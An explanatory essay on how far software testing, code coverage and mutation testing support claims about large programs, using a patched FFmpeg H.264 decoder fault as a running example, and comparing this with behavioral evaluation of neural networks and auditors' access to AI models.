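# What tests establish about very large programs, compared with behavioral evaluations of neural networks

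## What a test shows, and what differs between a program and a network

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Engineers test nearly every program they release. A million-line program is too long to read through, so an auditor, meaning here anyone who must judge a system, usually gets a record of passed tests as the main evidence. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly give their models prompts or tasks and score the answers. But programmers write out a program's decisions line by line, while a neural network acquires its decisions in training, so an auditor has different material to work with in each case.

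### Programs, tests and oracles

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out exactly, and its source code is the text in which people write and read them. The specification is what the program ought to do. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) uses the word only for the true requirements, which a requirements document may record wrongly. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the result, and a test suite is a collection of tests. The oracle is whatever decides whether each result is right. It may be an assertion (a line of code stating what must hold at that point), a reference program that gives the expected answer, a grader or a person.

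Staats and colleagues call an oracle complete if it passes every correct result, and sound if every result it passes is correct. An oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, in a setting where four decimals are enough, is incomplete and raises a false alarm. An unsound oracle lets wrong results through, usually because it checks only part of the program's output. At the extreme, an oracle that accepts everything is complete, and a suite built on it always passes. As Staats and colleagues point out, testing settles the cases tried only if the oracle is sound, though people often say it always does. In practice, oracles are rarely sound.

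### Four claims an auditor may want to make

A video decoder is a program that turns a compressed file back into pictures. If a decoder passes tests on 10,000 files, an auditor might want to tell a client any of four things about it.

| Claim | For the decoder | What it needs besides the passed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sample claim | It decoded these 10,000 files acceptably | A sound oracle |
| Equivalence claim | It decodes files as last year's version did | Grounds for thinking that any difference between the versions would have appeared on the files tried |
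| Rate claim | In real use it fails on fewer than one file in a million | Files drawn at random in the proportions that users supply them, and far more than 10,000 of them |
| Universal claim | No file makes it write outside its own memory | A trial of every possible file, or an argument that covers the untried ones |

Only the sample claim follows directly from the passed tests. A rate claim also depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of inputs in real use. A test suite seldom matches that profile, because testers pick files that are awkward or readily available. The universal claim is the hardest to support, and a single bad file refutes it.

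Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, called testing a very effective way to show the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". His essay *On the reliability of programs* illustrates this with a machine at his university that multiplied numbers of 27 binary digits. There were 2^54 possible multiplications, and at 2^14 a second, trying each of them once would take 2^40 seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its whole working life, and a sample could miss entire classes of critical cases.

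Dijkstra's remark has exceptions, which he knew. Hillel Wayne, a writer on software verification, lists three in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has few possible inputs, a tester can try them all. Tests also show whether the program is correct on the inputs tried. And a tester can sometimes divide the inputs into classes, prove that a right answer for one member of a class guarantees a right answer for the rest, and then test one member of each. This last method requires knowing how the program works inside. Dijkstra argued that anyone who treats a mechanism as a black box must try every input. Knowing the structure allows reasoning to replace most of the tests. Even then, Wayne adds, a proof establishes only that the program conforms to its specification, which may itself be wrong or incomplete.

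### What has to happen before a test fails

How much a passed suite is worth depends on whether its tests would have failed had there been a fault, that is, a defect in the source code. A faulty program can give right answers for years. Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Virginia, lists four conditions for anyone to observe a failure:

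1. The test executes the faulty code.
2. The execution puts the program into a wrong internal state, such as a variable holding the wrong value.
3. The wrong state carries through to the output or to the final state of the program.
4. The oracle examines the part that is wrong.

The slides describe a function that should count the zeros in a list, but its loop mistakenly starts at the second entry. Given the list 4, 6, 0, the function is briefly in a wrong state because it starts at the wrong position, but it still returns the correct count, 1. Given 0, 4, 6, it returns 0 instead of 1. Both tests execute the faulty line, but only the second triggers the fault, meaning that the output is wrong. Whether the test also detects the fault depends on the oracle, and one that checks only for crashes would pass both lists.

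### A fault that survived five million executions

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a much better hidden fault of this sort in FFmpeg, a library for encoding and decoding video that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested software projects in the world. Much of that testing is fuzzing, which means running the program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes.

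*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains how the bug works. In the video format H.264, each frame consists of one or more slices, which are runs of blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When the decoder smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs the pixels of a neighboring block, but only if that neighbor belongs to the same slice. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each position belongs to, and stores the slice numbers as 16-bit integers, from 0 to 65535. Before decoding, it fills the table with 65535, to mean "no slice". The slice counter, however, is a 32-bit integer that FFmpeg doesn't cap. If somebody builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the decoder eventually reaches slice number 65535, which matches the entries that mean "no slice". It then treats a block that does not exist as a real neighbor, writes outside its memory and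 crashes.

Stripped of everything else, the faulty decision is a function with one line in its body:

```
same_slice(table, left, current):
    return table[left] == current
```

The real decoder looks in more than one direction. The message attached to the repair, which *Commit graph* (2026) reproduces from FFmpeg's record of changes, mentions checks on the blocks above and diagonally above. The comparison has the same form there. These are the cases that matter:

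| The position to the left | table[left] | current | Function returns | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| belongs to slice 3 | 3 | 3 | true | true |
| belongs to slice 3 | 3 | 4 | false | false |
| belongs to no slice | 65535 | 4 | false | false |
| belongs to slice 65535 | 65535 | 65535 | true | true |
| belongs to no slice | 65535 | 65535 | true | false |

Decoding ordinary video executes the line constantly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had hit it five million times without catching the problem. Presumably none of those executions produced the wrong internal state, because real video uses a handful of slices per frame and a generated file is unlikely to contain 65,536. When the wrong state does arise, the decoder writes a few bytes outside its memory. This may not visibly change the picture, so a person watching the video could miss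 the error. Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer, which flags illegal memory accesses as the program runs.

The function also shows why testing every input doesn't make up for a weak oracle. At a million calls a second, a computer could test all of the roughly 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit numbers in about 72 minutes. If the test checked only that the function returns "true" exactly when the two numbers are equal, the function would pass on every pair. But the last two rows of the table contain the same pair with different right answers, so the oracle must also account for whether a real block lies to the left.

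For 16 years, a tester could truthfully have made many sample claims about FFmpeg's H.264 decoder. A claim that it rarely failed on ordinary video may well have been true too, but a low failure rate gives little assurance when an attacker chooses the file. The universal claim that no file makes the decoder write out of bounds was false throughout. The use of 65535 as a marker dates from 2003, when it was a latent mistake. Carlini and colleagues trace the vulnerability to 2010, when developers refactored the code, which means rewriting it with the intention of keeping its behavior. Testing the two versions for equivalence on ordinary videos would probably have shown no difference. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the fault as critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. FFmpeg's developers have since accepted a patch that rejects any slice number of 65535 or above.

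### Where a network keeps its decisions

Someone who suspects the comparison `table[left] == current` can ask which values make it give the wrong answer. Any entry below 65535 names a real owner, so the comparison is right as long as slice numbers also stay below 65535. This argument covers nearly all of the 4.3 billion pairs and leaves only the value 65535 to check. This is Dijkstra's method, and it works because the decision is written in the program's text. However, nobody had used it here. FFmpeg's source code is public, but its reviewers missed the fault until an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found it.

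A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs score well. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, converts a prompt into numbers, multiplies and adds them with its weights through many layers, and produces a score for each possible next piece of text. The code for this is short, and essentially the same code runs whether the prompt asks for a recipe for soup or for poison. (Some networks send each input through only part of their weights, but that routing also depends on learned numbers.) If the model refuses to give the poison recipe, the refusal results from this arithmetic and not from a condition that a programmer wrote, so an auditor who reads the code learns almost nothing about when the model will refuse.

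So the usual procedure is behavioral evaluation, judging a network by its outputs on chosen prompts or tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, calls such methods practical for auditing models at scale, but notes that results on a finite test set do not establish what mechanism produced the behavior. An evaluation therefore supports a sample claim, much as a test suite does. People often want a rate claim from it, and *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes the assumption they make, that performance on the evaluation prompts sets an upper bound on the risk in deployment. The paper considers an input feature that changes how the model behaves and appears with probability at most ε in the evaluation but at least δ in real use, where δ is much larger. Its example is a group of users who write mostly in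 toxic language, which the evaluation hardly contained. If ε is one in 100,000, then 10,000 independently drawn prompts have about a 90 percent chance of never including the feature. This is the same problem as with the 65,536 slices, except that a network has no line of code that might have made a reader suspicious.

The oracle is also less reliable, because a network rarely comes with an exact specification. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to derive one from the safety claims that developers publish about their models. The method alters prompts that a model refuses and counts an apparent failure when the model complies with the altered version. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these apparent failures, or 6.1 percent, as cases where the altered prompt still asked for the same thing and the model had really complied. The automated oracle therefore reported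 roughly 290 false failures, which makes it badly incomplete in the sense that Staats and colleagues use the word.

Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. For a program, white-box access means having the source code. For a network, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as access to the weights, the architecture (the layout of the layers) and the full activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on a given input. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. It gives a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts source code outside this scale, grouping it with training data, documentation and logs as "outside-the-box" access. Outside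 auditors of the leading AI companies' models seldom get white-box access. Often they can only send prompts through the developer's interface and read the replies, and when they can do this before a model's release, they rarely get to start more than a few weeks ahead.

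## Reading a code coverage report

When every test in a suite passes, either the program is mostly correct or the tests are too weak to expose its bugs, and the list of passes doesn't show which. Developers therefore often also report code coverage, the share of the program's statements, branches or conditions that the suite executes. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) note in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that this figure is available even when no test fails, which is when a suite is hardest to judge. Most widely used languages have tools that measure coverage, and many companies require it.

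### How a tool counts what ran

A coverage tool instruments the program, which means that it inserts extra instructions to record what runs. Take a function that prices a parcel at 5 euros, plus 10 if the parcel weighs more than 20 kg or goes by express:

```
price(weight, express):
    total = 5
    if weight > 20 or express:
        total = total + 10
    return total
```

An instrumented copy might look like this:

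```
price(weight, express):
    count[1] += 1
    total = 5
    if weight > 20 or express:
        count[2] += 1
        total = total + 10
    else:
        count[3] += 1
    return total
```

The prices stay the same. Once the suite has finished, the tool reads the counters. If `count[2]` is zero, no test added the surcharge, and if `count[3]` is zero, every test did. The tool calculates its percentages from the counters and usually also marks the unexecuted lines in the source code.

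Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran, and this function has four. Branch coverage, or decision coverage, is the share of decision outcomes that occurred. Here there are two, surcharge and no surcharge. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) looks inside the decision, which has two conditions, `weight > 20` and `express`. For each condition, the suite must show that changing it alone changes the outcome. Path coverage is the share of complete routes from the first line to the last. This is how the figures develop as a tester adds parcels:

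| Parcels tested | Statements | Branches | Conditions shown to matter (MC/DC) | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg, ordinary | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 25 kg, ordinary | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 10 kg and 25 kg, ordinary | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| The same two, and 10 kg, express | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The 25 kg parcel alone gives full statement coverage, but it doesn't test whether a light parcel escapes the surcharge. Two ordinary parcels give full branch coverage, but both tests would still pass if a mistake elsewhere in the program left `express` permanently false. MC/DC requires the express parcel, because only the two 10 kg parcels differ in `express` alone. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2^n. With ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests,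 compared with 1,024 for every combination.

Path coverage becomes much more demanding as soon as a function makes a second decision. Suppose the shop accepts coupons, and a programmer inserts two lines before the `return`:

```
    if coupon:
        total = total - 12
```

There are now four paths. A tester might try a heavy parcel with a coupon (3 euros), an express parcel without one (15 euros) and a light ordinary parcel without one (5 euros). These tests achieve full statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC but follow only three of the four paths. On the remaining path, a light ordinary parcel with a coupon costs minus 7 euros.

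Each additional independent two-way decision doubles the number of paths through a program. So n decisions give up to 2^n paths, which is 1,024 for ten decisions and more than a billion for thirty. Some combinations may be impossible, but loops add further paths, one for each number of repetitions. A program of a million lines contains many thousands of decisions, so its testers can cover only a tiny fraction of its paths.

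### Full coverage of a faulty line

Two ordinary tests bring the faulty comparison in FFmpeg to 100 percent on all of these measures. Its body was `return table[left] == current`, so a single call covers every statement and the only path. If a tester calls it once with two blocks from slice 3 and once with blocks from slices 3 and 4, it returns "true" and then "false". That covers both outcomes and, because there is only one condition, also satisfies MC/DC. Coverage records which code ran but not the values it ran on, so these figures don't reveal that the function gives the wrong answer when the current slice is number 65535 and the neighboring block doesn't exist.

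A coverage report would also have shown no unexecuted line pointing to the fault. Coverage tools can mark only existing lines as unexecuted, and the check that now rejects such slice numbers did not exist until FFmpeg's developers repaired the fault. The rejecting branch should now appear as unexecuted in any coverage report until a tester builds a frame with enough slices to reach it.

The automated tools that ran this line five million times missed the fault because fuzzers usually work on whole video files, and the file that triggers it is very unusual. It must contain 65,536 slices in a single frame, each valid enough for the decoder to accept. Unless slices overlap, the frame must measure at least 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, since every slice holds at least one block of 16 by 16. A real file has only a handful of slices per frame, so altering a few of its bytes won't produce such a frame.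 Even if a fuzzer built frames slice by slice and after each slice added another valid one 99 times out of 100, its chance of reaching 65,536 slices would be about 1 in 10^286.

Many fuzzers use coverage to guide their search. They keep an altered file if it executes code that no earlier file reached, and then alter it further. This works well for reaching unexplored code, but it doesn't help here, because a frame with 20 slices runs the same lines as a frame with ten, and the fuzzer does not count it as progress. A tester who called the function directly could supply the value 65535 in one line, but would first have to suspect that the value mattered.

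### Whether a higher percentage means a better suite

To find out whether test suites with higher coverage detect more faults, researchers need many suites and many faults, but nobody has a complete list of the faults in a large program. Most studies therefore count how many mutants each suite detects. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault. Two papers at the same conference in 2014 used mutants and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

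In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random suites from the developer-written tests of five Java programs, which ranged from roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. For each program, they drew 1,000 suites of each size, starting with 3, 10 and 30 tests and going up to 3,000 where the program had that many. They measured the agreement between coverage and effectiveness with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Groce and colleagues explain that a τ of 0.30 often means roughly that, of two suites, the one with higher coverage is twice as likely to be better at finding faults as it is to be worse.

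When suites of all sizes were mixed, τ between coverage and the share of mutants detected was between 0.79 and 0.95. Larger suites tend to cover more code and detect more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes then compared only suites with the same number of tests. This always lowered the correlation. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it was still between 0.46 and 0.85.

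They also calculated a second score, counting only the mutants in code that the suite had executed. Suppose suite A runs half of a program and detects 80 percent of the mutants there, while suite B runs 60 percent and detects 70 percent of the mutants there. If the mutants are spread evenly through the program, B detects more of them overall, 42 percent against 40, but A checks the code it runs more thoroughly. Among suites of equal size, coverage generally had only a low correlation with this second score. This matters to an auditor, who can already see from the coverage percentage how much of the program the tests run, but not how well they check it.

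A weakness of the study is that Inozemtseva and Holmes left out the mutants that even the developers' full suite missed, assuming that these mutants behaved exactly like the original program. In Apache POI this removed 35 percent of all mutants, presumably including some real faults.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, compared projects with one another. They began with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which 729 had tests. Many of those would not build, took too long or failed their own tests, which left 232 for the comparison of statement coverage with mutants detected. Each project counted once, with the suite its developers had written. Statement coverage explained 94 percent of the variation in the share of mutants detected (an R² of 0.94), and 72 percent when Randoop had generated the tests. Branch coverage explained slightly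 less, and path coverage clearly less. Suite size explained nothing more once statement coverage was included. The 94 percent is probably slightly too high, because the fitted line was forced through zero, which usually raises R². Still, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.82.

These findings are compatible. The GitHub projects ranged from almost untested to almost fully covered, and no suite can detect a mutant in a line it never runs, so the coverage percentage separates neglected projects from well-tested ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes asked whether it also identifies the better of two equally large suites for the same program. Both results also depend on mutants, and Groce and colleagues warn that this may favor coverage. Mutation tools place mutants in nearly every statement, but nobody knows how real faults are distributed, so statement coverage may track mutants more closely than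 real faults.

### The dispute over suite size

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that it is a mistake to compare only suites of equal size, though this looks like ordinary statistical care, such as comparing patients of the same age in a medical study. Gopinath and Holmes, from the two 2014 papers, are among the paper's eight authors.

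Part of their objection is that developers write tests to exercise a new feature or expose a defect, not to reach a set number. If a developer adds tests to raise coverage, the larger suite is part of the benefit of aiming for coverage. Comparing only suites of equal size removes this benefit, so coverage appears to help little. The number of tests is also a poor measure of effort, since one test may run a few instructions and another may run millions.

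The other part is statistical. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect it. A random tenth of the tests will include at least one of those 23 about 91 percent of the time. Because nearly every suite of that size detects the fault, the results vary little, and even a perfect predictor of detection could reach a correlation of only about 0.56. A researcher who found 0.5 would call it moderate, although it would be close to the maximum. This argument applies most strongly to studies of whether a suite detected one particular fault. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite detected, so the ceiling affects their figures less, but the objection about how developers really write tests still applies.

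Chen and colleagues then ran a comparison that avoids both problems. They used 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects with the faulty and repaired versions of each program. For each fault, they picked tests at random from the developers' suite but kept a test only if it executed code that the tests already chosen had not. On average, these suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites with the same number of tests. So coverage is useful for deciding which test to add next.

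Their work also gives reason for caution about using coverage as a grade. When they cut fault-detecting test suites down to smaller ones with the same coverage, the smaller suites often missed the fault. Two suites can therefore have the same coverage percentage even though only one of them catches a real bug.

### When a language model wrote the tests

Developers increasingly ask language models to write their tests, usually by showing the model the code to be tested. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied the effect on coverage figures in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* They took 318 methods (the functions of a Java program) from Defects4J and gave both the faulty and the repaired version of each to 11 models. They ran two of the models with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 13 settings. This produced 8,268 suites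 containing 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

When the models had seen the repaired code, coverage helped show which model wrote better tests. Across the 13 settings, average branch coverage had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs detected (this measure also runs from −1 to 1). The figure hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues kept exactly ten tests in every suite. They found little sign that suite size mattered, probably because each suite tested a single method, and a method with more behavior to check needs more tests. That fits Chen and colleagues' argument that size follows from what there is to test. However, 13 settings are few, and among suites from the same model the correlation was typically below 0.2. Coverage could help a company choose between models, but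 it was nearly useless for telling which of a model's suites were good.

When the models had seen the faulty code, the correlation was weak in every comparison. One of the bugs shows why. A method in a widely used Java library should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java can store text in several kinds of object, and the faulty version returned false when it compared "abc" in a String with "abc" in a StringBuilder. A model that read this version wrote a test that expects false, but the same model with the same prompt wrote a test that expects true when given the repaired version.

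The test that expects "false" executes the faulty code, triggers the fault and passes. Its oracle is unsound and incomplete, because it accepts the wrong answer and would reject the right one. More tests like this would raise coverage and make the bug look like intended behavior.

An auditor should therefore ask where the expected answers came from. If a model or another tool derived them from the code under audit, the suite records what the program currently does. It can support a claim that the next version is equivalent, since a test will fail if the recorded behavior changes. But it gives little reason to think the current behavior is right, even if coverage is high. The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at guessing what a programmer intended, but a coverage report doesn't show whether the model guessed correctly.

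### MC/DC in aviation

The strictest coverage rule in regular use comes from aviation. DO-178B, a standard the US Federal Aviation Administration has used in approving airborne software, requires full MC/DC for the most critical programs on an aircraft, and its successor, DO-178C, keeps this requirement. Few other projects go so far, although SQLite's developers also report full MC/DC for the core of their widely used database.

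Inozemtseva and Holmes suspect that the rule raises costs without necessarily raising quality. In their data, statement coverage, decision coverage and modified condition coverage ranked suites almost identically, with τ between 0.91 and 0.92. (Modified condition coverage is similar to MC/DC but stricter, and requires four tests instead of three for a decision with two conditions.) But the complete suites of their five programs reached only 9 to 70 percent modified condition coverage, and the random subsets reached less. They acknowledge that some earlier studies found a relationship with fault detection only at very high coverage, which their own suites rarely reached. Their data therefore do not show what happens at the 100 percent required in aviation. Zhao and colleagues found the criteria less interchangeable. When they pooled the counts from all methods, the correlation between statement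 coverage and modified condition coverage was only 0.32, compared with 0.97 in 2014.

How aviation engineers use the measurement may matter more than which criterion they choose. They write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests exercise. If a condition has never changed an outcome, they have to find out why. A test may be missing, or the code may do something that no requirement mentions. Because the expected answers come from the requirements, a faulty program isn't judged against its own output, as it was in the text-comparison example. The requirements may also be wrong, and MC/DC doesn't protect against that.

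### Starting with the lines that never ran

The strongest evidence in a coverage report is its list of unexecuted lines, because if no test ran a line, no test checked it. For JFreeChart, a charting library and one of the five programs in the 2014 study, the developers' 1,764 tests executed 54 percent of the statements. They provide no evidence about how the other 46 percent behave. In a program with a million executable lines, even 95 percent statement coverage leaves 50,000 lines that never ran. An auditor should look at what those lines do, because the percentage is the same whether they draw rarely used menus or reject malicious files.

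A coverage report can hide untested code. Gopinath and colleagues found that one of their tools, JMockit, left a class (a unit of Java code) out of the calculation if no test touched it. If the tests miss half of a program entirely and cover 90 percent of the rest, such a tool reports 90 percent instead of 45. The auditor should therefore compare the files in the report with the files in the program. A combined percentage can also hide gaps, since a few very long, well-covered functions can outweigh many short ones that no test runs. A report can also show lines as untouched when they did run, because a test that crashes the program may destroy the counters before the tool can save them.

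An executed line is much weaker evidence than an unexecuted one. Praphamontripong's slides list four conditions for observing a failure, and coverage establishes only one of them, that the code ran.

Essentially the same code runs for every prompt to a neural network, so one test brings statement coverage close to 100 percent and the report lists almost no gaps. Researchers have proposed counting activated neurons instead, but when a neuron is never activated, an auditor has no written description of its purpose to read.

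## Checking whether the tests would notice a fault

A test can execute a line and ignore what the line did. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, give the example of a function that copies stored data into a new buffer and returns the buffer:

```
view():
    buf = new Buffer()
    buf.append(internal_buf)
    return buf
```

The tests in this example call the function but never check the buffer's contents. A coverage report shows every line as executed, yet a programmer could delete the line that appends the data and all the tests would still pass. Mutation testing deliberately makes small damaging changes like this to find out which of them cause a test to fail.

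### The oracle problem

To check the buffer, a tester has to know what it should contain. Working out the right output can be difficult, and researchers call this the oracle problem. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between implicit and general oracles. An implicit oracle flags behavior that would be wrong in any program, such as a crash. The general oracle is the program's true expected behavior, which is usually vague and often unwritten.

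Implicit oracles are reliable and take little effort to use. One example is AddressSanitizer, the tool that detected FFmpeg's illegal memory access. Carlini and colleagues report that they used an earlier model to look for memory faults in the Firefox browser, and that all 112 bugs they sent to Mozilla were real. But implicit oracles don't detect a decoder showing the wrong colors or a shop charging minus 7 euros for a parcel. Tests for such faults need expected values, which somebody has to take from the requirements, a reference program or the program under test.

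A test may check too little, or it may expect the wrong answer. Mutation testing is good at exposing tests that check too little, but it doesn't show whether an expected answer is right.

### How to run a mutation test

1. Confirm that all tests pass on the original program.
2. Generate mutants. A tool applies mutation operators, which are rules for small changes, such as replacing `+` with `-` or deleting a statement.
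3. Run the tests on each mutant. If at least one fails, the suite has detected that mutant.
4. Inspect the survivors, the mutants on which every test still passes. Each one points to a possible missing test.
5. Set aside the equivalent mutants, those that behave exactly like the original on every input.

The mutation score is then

score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The parcel function from the coverage examples shows what this adds. It charges 5 euros, plus 10 if the parcel weighs more than 20 kg or goes by express. Three parcels (10 kg ordinary, 25 kg ordinary and 10 kg express) reached 100 percent on all four coverage measures. Here are five mutants of it, one for each type of operator that Google uses:

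| Operator | Change | Result with the three parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `total + 10` becomes `total - 10` | Detected: 25 kg costs −5 euros instead of 15 |
| Logical | `or` becomes `and` | Detected: 25 kg ordinary costs 5 euros |
| Relational | `weight > 20` becomes `weight >= 20` | Survives |
| Unary | `express` becomes `not express` | Detected: 10 kg ordinary costs 15 euros |
| Deletion | `total = total + 10` disappears | Detected: 25 kg costs 5 euros |

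The score is 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. One mutant survived because no test uses an ordinary parcel of exactly 20 kg, which costs 5 euros in the original and 15 in the mutant. Adding that test raises the score to 100 percent.

Equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program, make the formula harder to apply. *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on mutation testing, contains a function that finds the smaller of two numbers by returning `a` if `a < b` and `b` otherwise. Changing `<` to `<=` affects which one it returns only when the two are equal, so the result is always the same. No test can detect this mutant, and no general procedure can identify all equivalent mutants. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, say that around 10 to 15 percent of the mutants generated by rule-based tools are usually equivalent.

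Testers can raise a mutation score by setting aside undetected mutants as equivalent to the original program, even if some are not. Suppose a tool generates 1,000 mutants and the tests detect 800. The score is 80 percent if the testers set none aside, 89 percent if they set aside 100, and 100 percent if they assume that every undetected mutant is equivalent. An auditor should ask how many mutants the testers set aside, who looked at them, and whether the tool mutated code that no test runs. Many tools skip such code, and then the score covers only the part of the program that the tests run.

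### A perfect score for FFmpeg's faulty line

The faulty comparison in FFmpeg was `return table[left] == current`. Suppose a tester calls the function with three pairs of table entry and current slice: (5, 5), (4, 5) and (6, 5). It should return true, false and false. A tool can replace the comparison with any of the other five operators, or with a constant:

| Comparison | (5, 5) | (4, 5) | (6, 5) | Detected? |
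|---|---|---|---|---|
| `==` (original) | true | false | false | |
| `!=` | false | true | true | yes |
| `<` | false | true | false | yes |
| `<=` | true | true | false | yes |
| `>` | false | false | true | yes |
| `>=` | true | false | true | yes |
| always true | true | true | true | yes |
| always false | false | false | false | yes |

The tests detect all seven mutants, so the score is 100 percent. Detecting every mutant is a stricter standard than coverage. The two calls that gave full coverage in the previous section, with entries (3, 3) and (3, 4), would have missed the `>=` mutant. But none of the three tests triggers the real fault, which requires slice number 65535.

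Mutation testing relies on two assumptions, and this fault violates both. One of them, the competent programmer hypothesis, holds that programmers write nearly correct code, so their errors are small slips like the ones a mutation tool makes. Here the table, the counter and the marker are each reasonable and go wrong only in combination, so the fault didn't come from a mistyped symbol. A tool also can't delete the missing check, and a coverage report can't mark it as unexecuted, because the check was never in the code.

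The other assumption, called the coupling effect, is that tests which detect simple faults usually detect complex ones too. The three tests detected every simple fault in the comparison but missed the complex one that was actually present.

### Mutation testing at Google

Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time. Suppose a program has a million lines, a tool makes one mutant per line and the test suite takes ten minutes. Running the full suite on every mutant would take one computer about 19 years, or a thousand computers a week. Running only the tests that reach the mutated line takes far less time, but still a lot for a codebase like Google's, which has about two billion lines and tens of thousands of changes a day.

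Google's tool therefore mutates only lines that a programmer has just changed and that at least one test executes. It makes at most one mutant per line and shows reviewers some of the mutants that no test caught, next to the code. A reviewer who thinks one of these mutants matters can click once to request a test for it.

Even then, developers at first called 85 percent of the reported mutants unproductive. For instance, a test could detect a mutant that changes the initial capacity of a Java list from 64 to 16, but that test would also fail whenever somebody tuned the program's memory use. Petrović and colleagues responded with more than a hundred rules that suppress mutants in places such as logging statements, time limits and configuration flags. The share that developers considered productive rose from 15 to 89 percent. Many of the rules match function names, so they also suppress some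 useful mutants, but a check of 100 suppressed logging statements found only one with even marginal value.

These measures make the results useful to programmers but less useful to somebody auditing a whole program. Google doesn't calculate an overall mutation score, because it would take too much computation and wouldn't help programmers decide what to do next. Code that nobody has changed since Google introduced the tool may never have had a mutant.

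*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) examined the long-term effects of mutation testing using 14.7 million mutants from six years. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed when they edited that file again (a rank correlation of 0.9). In projects that used only coverage reports, the correlation was slightly negative. New mutants also became less likely to survive in files where developers had already seen many, which suggests that the tests had become stronger in general, not just against the mutants developers had been shown.

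Projects chose whether to join, so the teams that joined may have cared more about testing from the start. That would not easily explain why the amount of testing kept growing with exposure. A more serious limitation is that measuring with mutants favors tests that people wrote in response to mutants, and doesn't show whether those tests also catch real faults.

### Whether mutants stand for real faults

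Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the test suite with and without a test that exposes it. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if adding the test also detected mutants that the suite had missed, and 73 percent of the faults met this criterion. When the added test didn't increase statement coverage, it detected only two more mutants on average, so a real fault may correspond to very few of the thousands of mutants in a program.

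They judged that better mutation operators could capture another 10 percent of the faults. In one program, `-dim / 2` should have given −1.5 when `dim` was 3, but Java drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers, so the result was −1. They found no suitable mutation operator for the remaining 17 percent.

The results at Google were similar. Petrović and colleagues took 1,502 high-priority bugs and mutated the lines that each fix changed. For 70 percent of the bugs, at least one mutant survived the old tests but failed the tests that came with the fix. They conclude that mutation testing would have reported a warning in those cases before the bug was introduced. To prevent the bug, though, a developer would also have had to respond to the warning with a test that happened to trigger the real fault.

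They also looked closely at 50 of the bugs without a coupled mutant. For 23 of them, there is no obvious mutation operator, because the error was in something like a configuration or a high-level specification. They think mutation testing helps check whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether it was the right one.

A stricter definition of coupling gives lower figures. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* also takes into account how many tests fail and why. By that standard, 51 percent of 144 real faults had a strongly coupled mutant, and only about 10 percent of the 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault.

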